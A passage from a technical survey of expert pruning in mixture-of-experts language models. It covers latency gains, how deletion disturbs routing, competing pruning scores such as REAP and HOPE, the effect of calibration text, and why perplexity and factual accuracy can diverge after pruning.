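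Memory traffic is also too small to explain the whole gain. One expert from each of the 32 layers adds up to 5.6 billion weights, or 2.8 GB at 4 bits. An A100 can read that in about 1.4 milliseconds, but each such removal saved 3.8 milliseconds on average. Even if the software read every idle expert for every token, this would account for less than 40% of the saving. The software could not have been dequantizing all the idle experts to 16 bits in main memory either, because the reading and writing would take about 7 milliseconds per expert removed from every layer, which is more than the removal saved.

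The most likely explanation for the rest is a fixed cost for each expert in the layer, such as a loop that checks every expert for tokens. The saving is about 0.12 milliseconds for each expert deleted from each layer. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by profiling the software, but the total latency also suggests overhead. Each token uses 13 billion weights, which the GPU can read in about 3 milliseconds at 4 bits, but the unpruned model took 40 milliseconds and the pruned one took 25. Better software could therefore probably speed up the full model by more than pruning did.

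Lu and colleagues sped up Mixtral by removing two of its eight experts. The speedup seemed to come from using one GPU instead of two, but overhead for each expert may also explain some of it. Janati and colleagues used one GPU throughout, and the same cut gave them a similar gain, making the model 1.24 times as fast.

Even with efficient software, pruning can save time when the GPU processes many tokens together. If routing is random, a batch of $M$ tokens uses $N(1-(1-k/N)^M)$ different experts on average. The next table applies this formula to the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits, assuming that loading an expert takes as long as the arithmetic for 50 tokens, as it does on an A10.

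| Tokens processed together | Experts used, of 128 | Experts used, of 64 | Time saved by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 8 | 52 | 42 | 19% |
| 64 | 126 | 64 | 49% |
| 512 | 128 | 64 | 36% |
| 8,192 | 128 | 64 | 0% |

Pruning saves the most at medium batch sizes. With one token, both models read eight experts per layer. With 64 tokens, the original loads almost twice as many experts as the pruned model. At 8,192 tokens, arithmetic takes longer than loading, and both models do the same amount of arithmetic. These figures leave out attention and all software overhead. Real tokens also tend to share popular experts, so the original would use fewer experts than the table assumes, and pruning would save less at small batch sizes.

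Pruning and quantization can also increase throughput indirectly, because the memory they free can hold the key-value caches of more requests. The gain depends on the workload. The later comparison at equal memory includes serving measurements on a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5.

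## What happens to routing when experts are removed?

When an expert is deleted, the router has to send every token that used it to another expert. Rounding swaps experts mainly when their scores are nearly tied, but deletion forces a swap however far apart the scores are, so the replacement can be a poor fit for the token. The changed outputs then reach later routers and alter their choices too.

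### Deletion and masking

Software often stacks a layer's experts in large arrays. Jha prunes by copying only the surviving experts out of these arrays, along with their rows of the router matrix, and checks that every surviving weight matches the original byte for byte.

Deleting an expert this way has the same effect as masking it, which means keeping the full router but setting the expert's logit to minus infinity before the softmax. Let $R$ be the set of surviving experts and $T'$ the $k$ survivors with the highest logits. After renormalization, the gating weight of a selected expert is

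$$g'_i = \frac{e^{z_i} / \sum_{j \in R} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m \in T'} \left( e^{z_m} / \sum_{j \in R} e^{z_j} \right)} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{m \in T'} e^{z_m}}$$

The sum over $R$ cancels, so only the selected experts' logits matter, and neither procedure changes them. Jha uses this equality to test the pruning code by requiring a pruned model to give exactly the same output as the original with the same experts masked.

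### Two tokens that lose the same expert

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and an engineer deletes expert 2.

| Logits | Experts before | Gating weights before | Experts after | Gating weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10, 1.46, 1.41, 0.30 | 1 and 2 | 0.655 and 0.345 | 1 and 3 | 0.666 and 0.334 |
| 2.10, 1.90, 0.40, 0.30 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 3 | 0.85 and 0.15 |

The token in the upper row makes the same swap that a small rounding error caused in the earlier example. Its new expert had almost the same score as the old one, and the gating weights barely change.

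The token in the lower row had a margin of 1.50, so rounding could not have changed its experts unless some logit error reached 0.75. Deleting expert 2 sends the token to an expert with a much lower score. That expert gets little weight, so expert 1 supplies 85% of the mixture instead of 55%. The layer's output does not change for tokens that never used expert 2.

### How many routing decisions change

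Deleting half of a model's experts can affect almost every routing decision. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) checked how often the full router of Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, would have picked at least one deleted expert. This happened in 55% of routing decisions with a quarter of the experts deleted, 97% with half deleted and 100% with three quarters deleted. If the router chose experts at random, the first two figures would be 84% and 99%. Choosing carefully which experts to delete therefore prevents many of these cases at 25% pruning but very few at 50%.

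The router in the first mixture-of-experts layer still gives the remaining experts their original logits, because nothing before it has changed. After that layer, some tokens have different vectors, and attention spreads the differences to other tokens. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, ran 100 questions through an instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and compressed versions of it. The original and compressed models' sets of eight selected experts overlapped less in deeper layers, whether the compression method was pruning experts, merging them or compressing the inside of each one.

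No published study appears to have measured routing agreement in pruned and quantized copies of the same model. Sakthivel and colleagues counted swaps only after quantization, and Hyeon and Do excluded quantization. Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) both pruned and quantized the same models in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, but they measured quality and efficiency, not routing agreement.

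Pruning half the experts probably disturbs routing more than 4-bit quantization does, based on a rough comparison across models. If 97% of Moonlight's routing decisions lose at least one of their six experts, then pruning half the experts changes at least 16% of its selections, or about 44% if the six selections are independent. Quantization to 4 bits changed 7–10% of selections in the three models that Sakthivel and colleagues tested. A proper test would use one model and separate the swaps forced by removing experts from those caused by altered token vectors.

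### The error in one layer

Lasby and colleagues divide the damage to a layer's output into two parts. If deleting expert $j$ brings in expert $i$, the output changes by

$$y - y' = \underbrace{g_j E_j(x) - g'_i E_i(x)}_{\text{substitution error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m \in T,\, m \neq j} (g_m - g'_m)\,E_m(x)}_{\text{renormalization error}}$$

For the token with a near-tie, the substitution error is $0.345\,E_2(x) - 0.334\,E_3(x)$ and the renormalization error is only $-0.011\,E_1(x)$. For the token with the poor substitute, the two errors are $0.45\,E_2(x) - 0.15\,E_3(x)$ and $-0.30\,E_1(x)$.

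Lasby and colleagues then limit the size of the substitution error. The new expert had a lower logit than the deleted one, so its gating weight cannot be larger than the deleted expert's was ($g'_i \le g_j$). It follows that

$$\lVert g_j E_j(x) - g'_i E_i(x) \rVert \le g_j \left( \lVert E_j(x) \rVert + \lVert E_i(x) \rVert \right)$$

An expert should therefore be safe to delete if it has low gating weights and small outputs. The inequality is exact when the router renormalizes its gating weights, but using it to choose experts involves several simplifications.

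The analysis omits the renormalization error on the grounds that it only rescales the surviving experts' outputs. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that this error is usually small because deleted experts and their replacements both tend to rank near the cut-off. That is plausible for many tokens, but in the example with the poor substitute, expert 1's weight changes by 0.30, twice the new expert's weight.

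The bound also ignores the direction of the outputs. If two experts gave identical outputs with equal weights, swapping them would cause no error, yet the bound would be twice the size of the weighted output. A score based on the bound therefore cannot identify a redundant expert with large outputs. The analysis covers a single layer, so it leaves out the effect on later routers.

### Which expert to delete first

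Nobody knows in advance which expert will replace the deleted one for each token, so Lasby and colleagues use only the part of the bound that they can measure. Their method, REAP, runs calibration text through the model and gives each expert the score

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x) \rVert$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens that selected expert $j$. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

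Other methods use the same ingredients differently. Frequency counts the tokens that selected an expert. Expert activation norm (EAN) adds up the lengths of its outputs, and mean activation norm (MAN) averages them. These choices can lead to quite different deletions, as three invented experts show:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that select it | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | |
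| Typical gating weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | |
| Typical output length | 5 | 10 | 20 | |
| Frequency | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | B |
| EAN | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | B |
| MAN | 5 | 10 | 20 | A |
| REAP | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | C |

REAP protects rarely used specialists such as B by averaging over only the tokens that use an expert, but it therefore no longer minimizes the total error over all text. It would delete expert A before B, even though A contributes 20 times as much in total (1,000 × 0.2 × 5 against 10 × 0.5 × 10).

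Real models show the same split. When Jha kept half the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, REAP and MAN agreed on 92% of the experts to keep, and frequency and the sum of gating weights agreed on 94%. Scores from different groups agreed on only 56–64%, compared with about 50% for random choices. Neither group is always better. REAP preserved coding ability best on this model but did worse than the sum of gating weights on Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

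Pruning the least frequently selected experts can also remove a super expert, which few tokens may select even though the whole model depends on it. When Ali and colleagues ranked experts by frequency in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they had to exempt one super expert because the model collapsed without it.

All these scores use only the expert's output, but the next block takes the whole token vector as input, after normalization. The same output changes the normalized vector less when it is added to a longer vector. *FN-Prune* (2026) therefore scores each expert by how much removing it changes the normalized vector.

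### Counting pairs of experts

Deleting two experts that often work on the same tokens can do more harm than their separate scores suggest. The method of Tseng and colleagues, HOPE, records this for every pair in a layer. It builds a table $F$ whose entries are averages of

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert \cdot g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x) \rVert$$

over calibration tokens. The diagonal, where $i = j$, holds each expert's own squared contribution. HOPE then looks for the set of deletions with the smallest total over all entries of $F$ that involve only deleted experts.

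Suppose three experts have diagonal entries of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and two of them must be deleted. The first two have the lowest individual scores, so scoring each expert separately would select them. If those two often run together and their off-diagonal entry is 0.9, deleting both gives a total of 1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. If the third rarely runs with either and its off-diagonal entries are 0.1, deleting it and one of the others gives a lower total of 1.0 + 1.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.4.

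Tseng and colleagues found that the entries for pairs of experts in GLM-4.5-Air were on average 33% as large as the diagonal entries. HOPE chose the same experts as REAP when they set the pair entries to zero. With those entries included, HOPE had the best average rank (2.07) of five methods over 54 test settings, and its advantage was greatest when they deleted 40–50% of the experts. HOPE's calibration took 6–7% longer than REAP's.

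The theory behind HOPE only loosely supports the method. Tseng and colleagues prove that the squared substitution error is at most $(1+\rho)^2$ times the quantity they minimize, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the longest expert output to the shortest for that token. If the longest output is ten times the length of the shortest, the factor is 121. The proof averages over all tokens, but the method used in practice, like REAP, averages only over tokens that use the experts in question. Because $F$ multiplies lengths, it also counts two experts as reinforcing each other even when their outputs partly cancel.

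### Delete the experts whose routers changed least, or protect them?

Another approach is to choose which experts to remove based on how training changes the router. Janati and colleagues build on a 2024 theorem by Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues that supports deleting the experts whose router rows grew least in length during fine-tuning. But in the later theory described above, Chowdhury and colleagues give such experts more bits because quantization harms them more.

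The two theories compare different groups of experts. The 2024 theorem separates experts relevant to a task from irrelevant ones, whose router rows barely change during fine-tuning. The later theorem covers experts that have learned something relevant. Among these, the ones that handle rare tokens change less than the ones that handle common tokens. Both theorems can hold if irrelevant experts change least, experts for rare tokens somewhat more, and experts for common tokens most. An engineer could then delete the irrelevant experts and store the experts for rare tokens in more bits.

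The score doesn't show the boundaries between the groups. Deleting too many experts would remove specialists that should be kept under the later theory. A general-purpose model may also have few experts that are irrelevant to all of its users' tasks.

The two methods also measure different things in practice. For Mixtral, Chowdhury and colleagues used the final length of each router row. Janati and colleagues trained a small addition to the router for 500 steps, ranked experts by the absolute change in row length, and discarded the addition. An expert whose row shrinks a great deal would rank as important by absolute change, but would be pruned under the signed change used in the 2024 theorem.

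Their results only partly support the pruning rule. After half of Mixtral's experts were removed using the rule, the model scored 27.54% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 16% after random removal and 44.83% for the full model. But when only one expert was removed per layer, choosing experts by the size of their weights did 3.76 points better than the rule, so the expert whose router changed least is evidently not always the best one to remove.

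### Why merging can lose to deletion

If a merged expert takes over the gating weights of experts $i$ and $j$, it can reproduce their combined output only by computing

$$r(x)\,E_i(x) + (1 - r(x))\,E_j(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{g_i(x)}{g_i(x) + g_j(x)}$$

The share $r(x)$ varies from token to token, while the merged expert is fixed. If it computes a constant mixture with share $\alpha$, Lasby and colleagues show that the average squared error is

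$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g_i + g_j)^2\,(r - \alpha)^2\,\lVert E_i - E_j \rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose the two experts always have a combined weight of 0.4, but expert $i$ gets 90% of it for half the tokens and 10% for the rest. If the experts' outputs differ equally for both kinds of token, the best constant share for expert $i$ is 50%. The output for every token is then wrong by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 times the difference between the two experts' outputs. If the split were always 90 to 10, a constant mixture could match the original output exactly.

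This derivation assumes that the merged expert's output is a fixed mixture of the two original outputs. Actual methods average the experts' weights, which gives a different result because experts are not linear. Lasby and colleagues also assume that the error's three factors are only weakly correlated when they conclude that the error grows with the variance of $r$.

Even under these assumptions, merging is not always worse than deletion. Merging affects tokens that used either of the merged experts, while deletion affects only tokens that used the deleted expert. But the merged expert may be closer to the lost one than the router's next choice is. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is better for every distribution of tokens. They expect deletion to do better in models with many small experts, where each gating weight is small and the router varies its mixtures a lot.

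Their measurements fit this expectation. In the late layers of models with many experts, merging reduced the spread of the experts' average outputs by up to 100 times, whereas deletion left the remaining experts' outputs in place. When Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote long answers, the merged versions' predictions also diverged from the original model's faster than those of the version pruned with REAP. These results cover merging methods that sum the gating weights and average the experts' weights. Ali and colleagues note that REAM, a newer merging method that uses the router's weights and the experts' outputs, often outperforms REAP.

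### What to compute in place of a deleted expert

Sending the token to the next-best survivor is only one option. Ali and colleagues kept the set of deleted experts fixed and changed what the layer computed when the router would have chosen one of them. They tested

- a constant, which replaces the deleted expert's output with its average on calibration text (a method called MoNE),
- a "tilted novice", which adds a small linear correction to that average, based on the token vector, and
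- rerouting to the next survivor, with two ways of setting the gating weights.

With either the constant or the tilted novice, the router can still select the deleted expert, and the layer still applies that expert's gating weight. This avoids the forced swap to another expert, but routers in later layers still receive altered vectors.

The two versions of rerouting matter because some routers, including those of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, use the softmax weights of the selected experts directly, without renormalizing them. For the token with logits 2.10, 1.46, 1.41 and 0.30, the original weights of experts 1 and 2 are 0.456 and 0.240. Deleting expert 2 and its router row removes its term from the softmax denominator, which raises every remaining weight by 32%. Experts 1 and 3 then get 0.600 and 0.301, instead of 0.456 and 0.229 from the full router. The layer's contribution to the token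 vector becomes larger than in training.

The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests with half the experts deleted. "Training scale" means the gating weights follow the convention used to train the router.

| Model | Router renormalizes | Original | Constant | Tilted novice | Rerouting, training scale | Rerouting, other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | no | 66.76 | 49.09 | 52.54 | 51.48 | 48.08 |
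| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 67.15 | 59.84 | 60.32 | 61.19 | 56.52 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | yes | 71.48 | 60.24 | 61.61 | 60.06 | 58.38 |
| Granite-3.0-3B | yes | 61.82 | 45.27 | 48.64 | 46.74 | 44.65 |

Keeping the training scale was better in all four models, by 1.7 to 4.7 points, and the wrong scale always did worse than a constant. A router that doesn't renormalize needs the deleted experts' router rows to compute the right scale, because their logits belong in the softmax denominator. Such a model should therefore keep those rows after pruning, which takes very little memory, and block the deleted experts only at the selection step. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral renormalize, so deleting the rows is harmless.

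The tilted novice was the best replacement on three of the four models and added only 1.2–1.8% to the size of the three larger ones. Rerouting was best on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and added no parameters.

Ali and colleagues also tried giving the deleted expert's place and gating weight to the survivor with the most similar weights. This replacement scored 1.2 to 6.1 points below rerouting at the training scale. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, at most 3 of the 832 deleted experts had a survivor whose rescaled output predicted theirs even moderately well. So when Sakthivel and colleagues call experts substitutable, this can't mean that the experts are near-copies of one another.

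Another option is to keep every expert but narrow some of them. He, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *TENP*, delete the least useful neurons inside less important experts and leave the most important experts whole. They write that this preserves the model's routing. The router can still choose any expert, but a narrower expert gives a different output, so later routers may choose differently. With 60% of the expert weights left in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, their method averaged 51.98 on five tests, against 46.18 for the best method that deleted whole experts. Narrowing all the experts equally scored only 43.80, so the gain depended on sparing the important ones.

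### Retraining the router afterwards

Retraining can also adapt the router to the experts that remain. Methods that realign a quantized model's router mostly try to reproduce its original logits, but after pruning, some of the experts that had high logits are gone. Hyeon and Do instead train the router so that the pruned model's next-word predictions match the original's, leaving every other weight fixed. Training took about two hours for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 40 minutes for Mixtral.

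Hyeon and Do kept 80 of 128 experts per layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5 of 8 in Mixtral. Retraining improved most test scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B but made little difference to Mixtral's. They attribute this difference to the number of routes available. The pruned Mixtral has only 10 possible pairs of experts in each layer, while the pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 29 billion possible sets of eight.

Hyeon and Do conclude that a mismatch between the router and the experts is a primary cause of the lost quality, but the improvement from retraining the router doesn't establish this on its own. The retrained router may be compensating for missing experts by using the remaining ones differently, rather than correcting mistakes in its old choices. The same ambiguity arose with the 1.5-bit Mixtral described earlier, where retraining the routers recovered far more than restoring the original routes did.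 Retraining did not help models whose scores had fallen almost to zero after compression, probably because no selection of the remaining experts could make up for what was lost.

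## Which abilities survive expert pruning?

A model can lose half its experts and still write code almost as well, while its scores on other tasks fall sharply. Pruning is safest when the model has many small experts and is used for one narrow task. It also helps to use calibration text that resembles the task and a pruning score already tested on that model. Even then, serious damage may not show up on common benchmarks, and perplexity sometimes improves when the model breaks.

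### Keeping code and losing general knowledge

Lasby and colleagues used REAP, their score based on gating weights and output lengths, to remove a quarter or half of the experts from every layer of seven models, without retraining. Half of their coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and half from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. Their multiple-choice score averages eight tests. For both scores, they calibrated on code, adding examples of tool use and software repair for the two largest models. The table gives the scores with half the experts removed.

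| Model | Experts per layer | Coding, original | Coding, pruned | Multiple choice, original | Multiple choice, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 73.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 16 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 68.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 64 | 52.3 | 44.1 | 72.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 72.1 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 58.0 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
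| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

The three models that lost less than two points on coding all have at least 128 experts per layer. Mixtral, with eight, lost 44% of its coding score. But the number of experts does not fully determine the loss, since GLM-4.5-Air lost nearly four times as many points as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of experts.

On the multiple-choice tests, Mixtral and Llama-4-Scout lost only five or six points, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 22. One plausible reason is that small experts specialize more, so pruning can keep the ones that matter for code and delete the ones that matter for other subjects. Large experts are more general, so deleting one slightly weakens many abilities. Qwen3-Coder-480B lost only 5.8 points, perhaps because its calibration text was more varied.

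Matching the calibration text to the task also helped with mathematics and creative writing. Removing half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts lowered its mathematics score from 88.7 to 85.7 when the calibration text was mathematics, and its creative writing score from 81.1 to 71.8 when the text was stories. These results come from separately pruned models, and calibrating a single model on a mixture of the three kinds of text gave lower scores.

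Results on longer tasks were mixed. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs real software, Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 54.0 to 52.2 and Kimi-K2 rose from 55.4 to 57.6. But on tool use over several turns of conversation, Kimi-K2 fell from 35.5 to 26.3 with a quarter of its experts removed and to 16.4 with half removed. Qwen3-Coder-480B barely changed on the same test, from 38.0 to 37.1. The SWE-Bench scores may be slightly too high, because Lasby and colleagues restarted an attempt up to 20 times if the model did not produce a valid patch. They also used a setting that discourages repetition, a common symptom of a damaged model.

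### Calibration text decides what stays

Lasby and colleagues repeated the pruning with C4, a collection of general web text, instead of code. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with only a quarter of its experts removed. The unpruned model scored 55.8 on coding and 72.1 on multiple choice.

| Score used to choose experts | Coding, code calibration | Multiple choice, code calibration | Coding, web calibration | Multiple choice, web calibration |
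|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequency | 55.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 70.9 |
| expert activation norm (EAN) | 55.4 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| REAP | 55.1 | 66.5 | 50.8 | 70.2 |

Pruning calibrated on web text preserved multiple-choice scores, but models pruned by frequency or EAN lost all ability to code. Judged only by multiple-choice scores, these two models looked better than the one pruned with REAP. REAP preserved more coding ability, but its coding score still fell to 21.7 when half the experts were removed.

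He and colleagues found a similar effect between school subjects and code. They chose experts with EASY-EP, a score that combines the gating weight and the length of the expert's output vector with how much the token vector changes direction. The pruned model solved 43.7% of MBPP problems after calibration on code, 28.0% after mathematics and 6.3% after science questions. With their own method, which keeps every expert available but narrows many of them, the score dropped from 50.8% to 9.8% when they calibrated on science instead of code. Keeping the router's choices intact therefore doesn't remove the need for suitable calibration text.

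Calibration text from the right subject can still be too narrow. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, used 32 school mathematics problems from GSM8K to prune half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts with REAP. The model's GSM8K score fell only from 86.4 to 84.4, but its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from 90.0 to 48.0. Lasby and colleagues also used REAP on this model, with far more mathematics text from another collection, and its MATH-500 score fell only from 87.2 to 83.8. The two studies may differ in other settings, but the calibration text is the most obvious explanation.

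Pruning can also weaken a model's ability in a language that is scarce in the calibration data. When Wang and colleagues pruned this model after calibrating on C4, which is mostly English, its score on the Chinese exam C-Eval fell from 86.2 to 44.6, while its score on the English exam MMLU fell from 80.2 to 58.8.

Broader calibration text preserves more abilities, but the remaining experts may not have the capacity for all of them. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for biomedical work and then added general text to the calibration data. With half the experts removed, this raised the model's general score from 0.689 to 0.915 and barely changed its medical multiple-choice score, which went from 83.8 to 83.3. With three quarters removed, the general score rose from 0.387 to 0.597,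 but the medical score fell from 66.5 to 56.3.

### The best score differs between models

Jha compared several scores on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. The calibration text was 70% coding and 30% general conversation. The table gives the percentage of the 164 HumanEval+ problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Score used to choose experts | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, a quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
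|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| REAP | 89.6 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| sum of gating weights | 87.2 | failed | 89.0 |
| mean activation norm (MAN) | 88.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 |
| coding relative to general use | 20.1 | failed | 64.0 |
| random | 31.1 | failed | 9.1 |

On Qwen, REAP was clearly better than the sum of gating weights when only a quarter of the experts remained. With half remaining, the two methods differed by 2.4 points, which is only four problems and could be chance. On Gemma, the sum of gating weights was better by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.7–18.9), and REAP scored zero when a quarter of the experts remained.

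Pruning half of Qwen's experts with REAP also caused a loss that did not show up on HumanEval+ but did on MBPP+, a larger test with 378 problems. The MBPP+ score fell from 77.2 to 72.8, and the confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 7.7 points. On Gemma, pruning by the sum of gating weights left the MBPP+ score almost unchanged, at 74.1 compared with 74.9. Qwen's loss was mostly in general ability. Its perplexity on general conversations rose from 5.20 to 12.00, while its perplexity on code rose only from 5.38 to 5.49.

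Jha designed the score in the fifth row of the table to find coding specialists. It divides an expert's contribution on coding text by its contribution on general text. Experts that are important for every kind of text get a ratio near one, so they rank below specialists with small contributions, and pruning by this score often removes them. Adding the size of the contribution to the score improved the results, but they never matched REAP's.

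In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) removed 8 of the 32 experts in each layer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They tested the model on GSM8K, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and found a conflict between subjects.

| Score used to choose experts | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
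|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 126.02 | 88.86 | 76.67 | 64.47 |
| REAP | 145.04 | 89.31 | 73.33 | 47.72 |
| total router probability | 83.29 | 83.24 | 46.67 | 56.85 |
| random | 40.95 | 78.54 | 33.33 | 49.75 |
| MESA | 107.14 | 92.87 | 63.33 | 65.48 |

Pruning gpt-oss-20b with REAP preserved its mathematics ability but lowered its science score by 17 points. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trace this to how OpenAI trained the router. Developers usually add a small penalty for sending tokens to experts unevenly, but the researchers report that gpt-oss-20b's penalty was about 900 times as strong as Mixtral's. Its router therefore spreads probability almost equally over all the experts. An expert might receive 3.8% of mathematics tokens and 2.4% of code tokens, but its average share across all subjects is about the same as any other expert's.

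Their method, MESA, estimates how much each subject would lose from the planned deletions. It then raises the scores of the experts that the worst-hit subject uses, and repeats this until the losses are more even. On gpt-oss-20b, it avoided the collapse in science but did worse on AIME.

Near-uniform routing can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose routing is much more selective. After Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a quarter of its experts with REAP, GPQA fell from 71.2 to 53.5 and AIME from 75.6 to 35.6. With MESA, they were 67.9 and 72.2. On Mixtral, however, MESA retained only 63% of the original average accuracy while REAP retained 98%, so a pruning score that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

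### How a broken model can have better perplexity

Deleting experts at random gave gpt-oss-20b by far the best perplexity in the table but the worst mathematics scores. Jha found an even larger mismatch between perplexity and performance in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing a random half of its experts improved its perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82 but lowered its HumanEval+ score by 58 percentage points.

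This is possible partly because perplexity averages over all tokens, while a single wrong token can make a program fail. Suppose the original model gives 99 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.20 each, and gives the token that correctly ends a loop a probability of 0.90. Its perplexity over the 100 tokens is 4.9. If a damaged model gives the ordinary tokens 0.22 and the loop-ending token 0.01, its perplexity is 4.7. The damaged model predicts the text better on average but will almost never write the correct program.

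The test also gives the model the correct preceding text, so it misses mistakes that build on one another. Jha's randomly pruned model started repeating itself when it wrote code.

These two reasons explain why perplexity can miss damage, but not why it can improve. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that a smaller pool of experts pushes the router toward the strongest ones. That can't explain the result for random deletion, because the four highest-scoring experts in a random subset never have higher logits than the four highest in the full set.

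A likelier reason is that developers trained these models to hold conversations and solve problems, so plain text is unfamiliar to them. The original gpt-oss-20b has a perplexity of 126 on Wikipedia text, which is extremely poor for a capable model. If it is often confidently wrong about such text, damage that makes its predictions less confident could lower its perplexity. Jha's Gemma results fit this explanation, since removing a quarter of the experts with REAP lowered perplexity on plain coding text from 12.2 to 10.6 but improved neither coding score. Every pruning method Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tried on Mixtral, whose original perplexity was 4.78, raised perplexity.

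Formatting can affect perplexity more than pruning does. Adding the markers that normally separate conversation turns raised the unpruned Gemma's perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, although the same model solved 92.7% of HumanEval+ problems.

### Factual errors that ordinary scores miss

A pruned model can also write fluent but less accurate text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four models after calibration on biomedical text, using three language models to judge whether summaries contained claims the source did not support.

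gpt-oss-20b kept 96.9% of its original score on biomedical writing tasks after EASY-EP removed half its experts. But 17.3% of its summaries of related research contained unsupported claims, up from 10.5% with three eighths of the experts removed. Its ROUGE-L score, a common measure of word overlap with a reference summary, barely changed, at 0.102 compared with the original model's 0.100. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the share of summaries with unsupported claims rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, while the overall writing score fell by only 7.9%.

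Qwen3.6-35B-A3B held up better, keeping nearly all its biomedical writing ability after half its experts were removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the difference to its 256 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b. However, Nemotron degraded earlier than the Qwen3 model in their tests, even though both have 128. Nemotron's mixture of attention and Mamba layers may make it more fragile.

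At 75% pruning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's summaries shrank from 205 words to 97. Shorter summaries contain fewer claims, so judges comparing the pruned model directly with the original less often found that it had made more errors. Yet the share of summaries with an unsupported claim rose from 11.9% at 50% pruning to 17.9%, and the summaries omitted more of the important information.

Performance outside biomedicine declined with less pruning. Removing one eighth of gpt-oss-20b's experts lowered its average score on general tests by 32.4%. With three eighths removed, 11.1% of its news summaries contained unsupported claims, compared with 1.3% before pruning.

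There is only weak evidence that light pruning preserves factual accuracy. On the eight lightly pruned examples that people also checked, the language models used as judges agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict. In one summary, a model with a quarter of its experts removed wrote "mg/ml" instead of "ng/ml", a millionfold error, and two of the three judges missed it.

### Do the collapses come from deleting super experts?

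Some pruned models repeat themselves until they reach their length limit, as models without their super experts do. Removing the least frequently selected quarter of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B lowered its coding score from 63.6 to 51.6. Removing half lowered it to 1.0, though its multiple-choice score was still 50.6. Losing super experts could cause this pattern, but so could losing most of the experts that handle code.

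Frequency and the sum of gating weights barely reflect the critical work that super experts do on the first token. REAP, EAN and MAN include the length of the expert's output vector, so they should detect the enormous value there, but long passages dilute it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert receives 128 tokens from a passage of 2,048. A single output of length 744, the largest value that Su and colleagues recorded, would add 5.8 to that expert's mean output length, but only 0.7 in a passage of 16,384 tokens. Jha's ratio of coding to general use has a different weakness. A super expert does the same thing in every text, so its ratio should be close to one.

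Lasby and colleagues observe that pruning often preserves experts with unusual average outputs, but neither they nor Jha checked whether the deleted experts included any super experts. The most direct evidence is the earlier example of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Some collapses have causes other than the loss of super experts. Pruning Qwen3-30B-A3B by frequency or EAN, with calibration on web text, reduced its coding score to zero but lowered its multiple-choice score by only about one point. When Su and colleagues skipped the model's three super experts, it lost 15 points on a similar set of tests. The web-calibrated models therefore probably kept at least some of their super experts and lost experts that matter for code.

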